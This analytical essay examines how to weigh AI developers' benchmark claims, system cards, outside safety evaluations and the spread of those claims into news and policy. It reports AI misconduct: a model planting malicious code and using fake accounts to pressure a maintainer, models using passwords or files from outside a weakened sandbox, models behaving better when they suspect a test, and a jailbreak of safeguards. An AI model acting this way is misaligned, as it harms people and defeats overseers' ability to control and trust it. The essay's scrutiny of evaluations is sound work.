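Selection can make even a very good test almost uninformative. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of a favourable result if a company's claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 8.

If the company runs ten independent tests of this kind and announces a success if at least one is favourable, a false claim has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing a favourable result, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.5.

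| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran one test, and it was favourable | 8 | 89% |
| At least one of ten tests was favourable | 1.5 | 61% |
| Exactly eight of ten were favourable | about 830,000 | over 99.99% |
| Exactly one of ten was favourable | about 0.00001 | 0.001% |

Eight successes in the ten tests would come close to proving the claim, while one would almost refute it, since a false claim would produce one success on average. In either case, a company could truthfully announce that its model had passed the test, so readers need to see all ten results to judge the claim.

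### One model, two scores

Benchmarks run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes it information and controls what it can remember. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, reports that changing only the harness shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The harness mattered much more in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used OpenAI features that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting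 that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a correction by TNW, a technology news site that had repeated the comparison. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, because it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*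 (2026) that July.

The same row gave 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TNW reports that the model cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

Both harnesses are reasonable. The standard one shows how models compare under the same conditions, and OpenAI's shows what a customer can get from Astra using features that any developer can switch on. But when one model is scored in the standard harness and another in OpenAI's, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the software.

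OpenAI also stated that each figure was the highest score achieved at any effort level. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, because the six scores with OpenAI's features average 98.3%.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it could rarely solve. OpenAI reported both figures and put the lower one, for a single attempt, in its table.

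The table was less helpful for comparing Astra with its competitors. In an archived version, ten of the 12 rows on science and health, alignment, and handling long documents had no score for any other company's model. There may be good reasons for the gaps, as some of the tests were OpenAI's own and running them on rival models costs money. Still, nine of those rows could show only that Astra had improved on Sol, and the tenth had no score even for Sol.

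TNW cites a *Fortune* investigation that compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five figures had later been changed. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Other edits favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. That is a fair explanation for small changes, but it also means that a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

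### What the scores do establish

Independent testers often get the same results as developers, as Epoch AI found for GPQA Diamond, even though groups word the instructions differently. When Epoch varied the wording and the randomness setting for one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the range expected by chance on a test of 198 questions. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 96.0% on the same test and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, a difference of one or two questions.

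When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the tester's setup may be the cause. Epoch AI ran open models through several commercial hosting services and found that some cut answers short or returned errors. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. A lower independent score is therefore a reason to compare the test settings before accusing the developer of inflating its results.

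As with the tar ratings, reproducing a score confirms the number but not what it means. Any laboratory that tests the same model on a contaminated benchmark will get the same inflated score.

Some gains are too large for selection among similar versions to explain. On ARC-AGI-3, scores in the standard harness rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, far more than a company could gain by choosing the luckiest of several equal models. Luck would also add little on tests of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of real paid freelance projects that measures how often an AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5%.

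If a company tested ten models on 100 projects, and each had a true success rate of 2.5%, it could expect the best of them to complete only about five, even on a test this small. If a later model completed 40, choosing the luckiest version could not explain the score.

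## What do system cards and outside testers establish about safety?

A company can prove that its model has an ability by letting other people check the work. Proving that a model is safe is harder, because safety is about what the model won't do, including in situations nobody has tried. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test runs. Its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence range. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 incidents. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use.

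### What a system card contains

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a long system card on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models are the same underneath, but Fable, which anyone can use, has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section. The card starts with the model's training, then covers the tests required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Later parts cover hacking, safeguards against misuse, and attacks that hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. The longest part covers alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. Findings by two outside testers, the non-profit METR and the UK government's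 AI Security Institute (AISI), have their own subsections among Anthropic's results.

Readers of such a card need to separate measured results, interpretations, risk ratings and promises, because each calls for a different kind of check. In one of the card's biology tests, for example, teams used the model to write research reports, which graders then scored.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would check it |
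|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Other graders, or teams working without the model |
| Interpretation | The model is "highly capable" of supporting literature review but judges novelty poorly | Experts reading the same reports |
| Risk rating | The model has not reached CB-2, Anthropic's second biology threshold | A definition of the threshold, fixed before the test |
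| Promise | Anthropic "will publicly release key information" about its evaluations | Later publications |

The promise comes from Anthropic's published policy, not from the biology test, and the card partly fulfils it.

Even the measured results differ in strength. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other. These figures record what the participants believed, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in Becker's trial did.

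Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not reached CB-2 but says Anthropic should state what score would have crossed the line. Without that information, readers can see that the scores rose and the rating stayed the same, but not how close the model came to CB-2. Mowshowitz describes the usual procedure as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", but says it mostly leads to good decisions.

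Cards also contain ordinary mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the rating in the body. It also withdrew a description of a grading change that engineers had not yet made when they ran the published tests. Such corrections are the right response to an honest error, but a journalist who had read only the summary before 25 June would have reported the wrong rating.

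### How a model gets a "low" rating

TrustList, a software directory, reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic considers the model's misalignment risk still low. This is the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions when the stakes are high. TrustList also reports that the model matched or outperformed Anthropic's recent models on most alignment measures. To its credit, TrustList tells buyers that this is Anthropic's own assessment.

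The strongest published result in favour of Mythos 5.2 comes from a test in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to limit what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox to see whether models would exploit the gaps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. In a test of any reasonable size, a fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance, so the models' behaviour did change.

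Getting from that result to the word "low" requires several judgements. Someone has to decide that the sandbox scenarios are a fair guide to other dangerous situations, such as managing a company's servers, and weigh how bad the failures are. A rate of 3.1% would be alarming if each case were an attack on a hospital, but much less so if the model had mostly opened files it did not need. The word is also justified only if the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the sandbox.

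A rating can also depend on what a model cannot do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on whether the model can reason without revealing it, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. A model with bad intentions that is bad at keeping secrets is less dangerous, because people will probably catch it. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI were weakening, some faster than expected. As they weaken, a "low" rating has to rest more on evidence that the model is well behaved.

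Anthropic sometimes rates one model by comparing it with another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, the company said that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated "very low", and that it had found no new alignment concerns in Opus 5. The comparison saves work and is reasonable within limits, but any mistake in the older rating carries over to the new one.

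An incident in July 2026 gave a reason to reconsider the older rating. During a cybersecurity test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real piece of software and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of the same model, so this was the model whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low" the month before.

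In the card for the next version, 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company that treated the rating as advertising would have left it unchanged. It also shows that a few weeks of events can change a rating, even one backed by a long document.

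The labels are vague. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so risk can rise without the label changing. None of these ratings gives a probability, so two readers could agree that a risk is "low" while one means one chance in a hundred and the other means one in a million.

Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. This agreement carries some weight because Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's separate decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. But Mowshowitz's agreement is based on Anthropic's evidence, not on new tests of the model.

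### When a model suspects a test

AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without believing it, or notice a test without changing its behavior. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

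If *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *p* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *q* its rate in the rest, then its overall rate is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the testers' runs, they will see bad behaviour in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of runs with ordinary users, those users will see bad behaviour in about 18%.

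These rates are invented, and if *p* and *q* are equal, the model's suspicion makes no difference. But testers have few runs from which to estimate *q*, the rate of bad behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test. In a test with 1,000 runs and a 96% rate of suspicion, only 40 runs resemble ordinary use. Even if the model never behaves badly in those 40, *q* could still be about 7%. The 40 runs may also be unusual in some way, such as being very short.

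Anthropic checks a model's internal states, as well as its words, for awareness of being tested. For the system card, an investigator with tools for reading those states examined each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96% because the figures come from different tests, and considering the possibility of a test is a much lower bar than acting on it.

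cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. That is the missing piece of information in the formula above. Researchers can look for it by suppressing the internal signals of awareness and running the tests again. Anthropic did so with some earlier Claude models, and their behaviour got worse. The company does not hide the problem in Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic accepts that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

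The sandbox results may therefore mean that Mythos 5.2 is better behaved than Mythos 5, or that it is better at recognising a test. Researchers had already faced this question with earlier models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations may be partly right.

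Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers recreated the July test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. If a model is reckless only because it believes nobody is real, tests will make it look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

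That excuse is weak here, because the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that attacks someone on a flimsy theory that they don't exist could do the same outside the test. Good behaviour deserves less weight under the same conditions, because a model that thinks it is in a test has a possible reason to behave well that it won't have later.

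Volkswagen created a similar problem when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, because the ability can come with general intelligence. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees this ability in its newer models. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its staff use them for real work. Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem, but it can reveal only the dangers that come up in that work.

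### What auditors found in the documents

A developer selling a model wants high scores on most tests of ability, but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A tester who gives the model poor tools or too few attempts will make it look safer. The choice of harness greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on a puzzle benchmark, and a similar difference on a test of weapons knowledge could determine whether a model seems dangerous.

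Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. Its 28 criteria fall under six headings:

1. what danger the test relates to, and which results would rule it in or out
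2. how the testers built and graded the questions
3. which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards active, and how they got its best performance
4. the scores, with their uncertainty
5. how human experts or another comparison group did
6. what the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind

STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could describe a useless test in full detail and meet most of the criteria. The standard lets a developer withhold details that could help someone plan an attack, provided that an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and confirms in the report that it has seen them.

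*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then settled their differences with a third analyst. The researchers sent the results to the companies for comment.

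The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report's best score was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria used in the overall comparison, so each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. None of the reports gave a sample question or a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, and none specified concrete results that would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

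Some of these omissions greatly changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, which favors Gemini in that comparison, but Google's chart gave readers little reason to suspect that Gemini's scores were close to the experts' on any test.

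The o3 report used a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer from several options. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no increase in risk. The test's makers recommend a harder version in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did not conceal its choice, since it disclosed which version it used and the makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish between the two models.

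Anthropic tested Opus 4 with 33 private questions about biological weapons. It gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested facts anyone could look up or the practical judgement an attacker would need. With so few questions, the standard error for a model that gets about half of them right is nearly 9 percentage points.

The three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other companies published less, and some published no report for their leading models. A 2025 comparison can't show how good the cards of late 2026 are, but Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology threshold suggests that at least one of the gaps remains.

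Developers report even less on subjects other than dangerous capabilities. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Coverage was sparse and often superficial, and coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. The paper's final version compares the reports with 248 third-party sources, which covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

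The comparison is a little unfair to developers. The team found many of the outside papers by searching for subjects such as bias, but it collected developers' reports by model, whatever subjects they covered. The most important finding doesn't depend on the comparison, though. Outsiders can measure a model's bias by asking it questions, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, how much energy the training used, or what it paid the moderators. Developers told the interviewers that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

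The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader, scoring developers on 100 indicators from training data to distribution. It includes fewer models, 14 in the edition that Reuel and colleagues discuss, and covers risk testing only in general terms, such as whether a developer has tested for unintentional harm. A company can earn a high score by being open about its models, even if one of them is dangerous.

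### Who does the testing

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside groups ran the other 166 or so, just over two per card. The same few groups appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test. The outside groups' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain.

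The map includes only what testers and funders disclose. It also weights every evaluation equally, so a month-long METR investigation counts as much as one run of a multiple-choice test. Although the 68% fairly reflects who appears in system cards, it is a poor measure of who supplies the important evidence.

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can start during a model's training, while an outside group may get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Developers can also read the model's internal states, examine its training, and watch their own staff use it. Anthropic's 43% figure came from that kind of access.

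Security is another argument for keeping tests in-house, since every extra organisation that holds a powerful unreleased model adds a place where something can go wrong. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. But AISI's incident was one of several across the industry, so moving a test inside a company doesn't make it secure.

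Some outsiders accept much of this. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between producing facts about a model and analysing what they imply, and expects developers to produce most of the important facts. On this view, outsiders help more by reviewing the company's whole argument than by repeating its experiments. Their review still depends on the company handing over all the facts, which U.S. Radium did not do.

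### What makes an outside test independent

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful, now that leading companies have committed to letting evaluators into their operations. Access alone doesn't establish much, because an evaluator might spend only a week with a model, answer only the question the company asked, and need the company's approval to publish. Readers would then learn only what the company was willing to disclose.

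Evaluators need access to the version of a model that suits their question. To find out whether the model could help make a weapon, they need a version without safeguards, because they may otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Results from that version don't show whether ordinary users are safe, so testing that requires the version those users get, with its safeguards.

Testers should also be able to choose the questions, or at least add their own. In the virology test, changing the answer format alone turned "no change" into a nine-point rise. A company that chooses the format can therefore influence the result even when the tester is honest.

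Money and future access both give testers a reason to go easy on developers. A reader of Buck's post compared testers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and kept quiet about its fraud because Enron was too valuable a client. Buck found the tension concerning but replied that Redwood was mostly free of it, because losing its official relationships with developers would be unpleasant but wouldn't threaten its survival. By that standard, a tester that takes no money from developers can still depend on them if it has no work without their cooperation.

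A tester's right to publish lets readers compare its account with the developer's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included findings by Eleos AI Research, and a day later Anthropic corrected them to match the latest version of the group's own report. The mismatch was probably innocent, but readers would have no way to notice a deliberate one without a separate report from the tester.

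Testers can't always publish their findings in full, because they may see trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Readers then get a conclusion based on facts that stay private. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, and gives METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as an example. Readers of such a review have to trust the reviewer's judgement as well as its honesty. A summary can also leave out how strong the evidence is. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes one set of METR's findings as "consistent with" its own assessment, which could mean that the findings strongly support the assessment or that the test was too weak to contradict it.

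Evaluators who get no access must decide how to rate what a company keeps secret. If they assume the worst, they may give the company a lower rating than it deserves. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers from public information, marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind came to see the ratings as less credible. If evaluators make their best guess instead, a company with problems gets a better rating by hiding them. Readers can correct for the first approach more easily, as long as the rating makes clear that "poor" may mean "undisclosed".

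Independent tests also do little good if nobody acts on them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation groups. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

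Companies may have done more than this suggests. The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding that prompted it. A developer that quietly retrained its model after reading a critical report would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons not to announce fixes, since an announcement can reveal a weakness that older models still have. But users can't rely on fixes they don't know about, and the tester can't check whether those fixes worked.

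The July incident shows how strict the Belfer study's definition of a response is. Anthropic did its own analysis of what Mythos 5 had done at AISI, and it raised its risk rating after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Neither step would count as a response, because neither changes a model, adds a safeguard or restricts access.

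## How do company announcements reach news reports and government decisions?

Most officials and voters will never read a system card. They hear about a new model from the news, or from someone who follows the news. In the simplest case, a company makes an announcement and journalists report it. A think tank or consultancy then cites the news story in a paper, and a government document cites the paper. Each writer along the way can check the claim, but passing it on unchecked is much quicker.

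Some claims skip steps, and others start in government. A British estimate of how much AI could save public services started inside the government with a warning attached, but the warning was missing when a think tank made the estimate public. In June 2026, the US Treasury secretary heard by phone about a finding on one of Anthropic's models, and the next day the government forced the company to withdraw two models.

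### How far the news relies on companies

Journalists have a practical reason to start with the company's account. On the day of a release, often only the developer and the testers it invited have tested the model. Baack and colleagues argue that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the way developers establish what their models can do, for researchers as well as the public.

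Baack and colleagues cite two studies of how news organisations cover AI. Nielsen (2024) found that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and that reporters often take claims about what AI can do at face value. Magalhães and Smit (2026), who analysed AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, were less critical. They found that reporters treat AI's impact as inevitable but its course as open to dispute, and don't necessarily add to the hype. Both studies could be right, since a reporter can quote people who disagree about where AI is heading and still accept a company's description of what its product does today. Baack and colleagues don't report a figure from either study for the share of AI stories that depend on company sources.

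Vendors' claims are hard to count in policy documents, and a count of citations would understate the companies' influence. An official who cites a university paper that a company helped write will appear to be citing only a university, and a decision based on a phone call may cite nothing. Companies can also influence policy without supplying evidence. Khanal and colleagues (2025) describe the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention to a problem, offer a technical solution and use their resources to shape political institutions. Individual cases show how a claim reaches policymakers, but not how often this happens.

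### "80% of ransomware attacks"

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025 a research group at MIT's business school published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025). Two of its four authors were at MIT. The other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, and such companies do better when customers think attacks are getting worse. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, Safe Security was funding the collaboration, and two MIT professors sat on one of its boards.

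The paper covers 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and links 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that it says used AI. Its attack counts for eight groups, from 815 for LockBit down to 74 for Funksec, add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers therefore counted every attack by any gang they had classed as an AI user. If AI had played a part in one in ten of those attacks, the share involving AI would have been about 8%. The result also depended heavily on a few decisions about which gangs to include. Leaving out LockBit would have lowered it from 81% to 52%.

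Some of the evidence for those decisions was very thin. For Akira, a gang with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but 2025 was after the period in which the paper counted attacks. It also lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

The claim became stronger within the paper itself, before any journalist saw it. In the body of the paper, the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, AI "drives" 80% of them, and in the title they are "AI-Driven". MIT Sloan then promoted the work in an article on its website. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site that the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar's headline, *Only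 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, inverted the figure, which made the remaining 20% sound like a finding too.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he objected that it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and said this was untrue of the groups he followed. MIT Sloan took the paper down. Michael Siegel, its lead author, replied that its main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. That position is sensible, but the paper should not have put a measurement of criminals' AI use in its title while calling for a way to measure it.

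TechRadar and Techzine also cited Google's AI search summary, which contradicted the figure, as if it were a further check. Such summaries draw on web pages, so by then this one may only have been repeating Beaumont.

Besides criticising the paper, Beaumont wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", because the companies that clean up after attacks kept finding the old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes the passage. His argument was good evidence about 2025, but it soon became dated. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, saying that he used one of Anthropic's less powerful models to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. That one demonstration in 2026 doesn't support the 80% figure, which was based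 on attacks from 2023 and 2024, but it does mean that nobody should treat the figure's withdrawal as evidence that criminals can't use AI this way.

### A government estimate without its warning

The Tony Blair Institute's estimate that AI could save the British public sector £40 billion a year relied on an assumption about replacing staff, but daverog traces it further back, to an unpublished analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, a UK government unit. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, mentioned the analysis in a report and warned that the unit "did not examine the feasibility of delivering these productivity gains". According to daverog, neither body suggested that the gains would arrive within five years. The institute added that timetable, which let it claim savings of £200 billion.

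The savings come to £200 billion over five years only if they average £40 billion a year. If they built up in equal steps and reached £40 billion in the fifth year, the total would be £120 billion.

The institute doesn't sell AI, and daverog credits it with setting out its argument and references clearly enough for readers to trace them. This is one newsletter writer's reconstruction, and the earliest source it reaches is a document the public can't read. But if it is right, a minister who quotes the £40 billion is repeating the government's own estimate without the auditors' warning that nobody had checked whether it was achievable.

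Forecasts like this can circulate for years before anyone can test them. In 2022 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the "metaverse", a network of virtual worlds. News outlets reported the prediction widely. It is now plainly wrong, but until then sceptics could only say that it sounded unlikely.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It first gave access to 12 American companies so they could fix flaws in their own software before criminals found them, and later added others. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

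Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

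The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

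The finding is hard to dismiss as a commercial attack because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the report damaged the company.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were no longer available.

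### What the officials knew

Everyone involved accepts that the jailbreak worked, but their descriptions of what it let people do differ widely.

| Who described it | What the jailbreak produced |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" |
| Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic gave the report | Answers to questions that people defending software normally ask |
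| Sources familiar with the events, in Axios | Access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security |
| David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump | "operability of a cyber weapon" |
| Anthropic, 30 June | Several vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit the flaw |

The first of these comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and the last from its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic left the exploit code, the detail closest to Sacks's description, out of the first statement. It wrote that statement within hours of receiving the order, so the omission may have been innocent, but it made the finding look milder. Sacks's phrase appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought its legal basis was plausible but the facts were murky.

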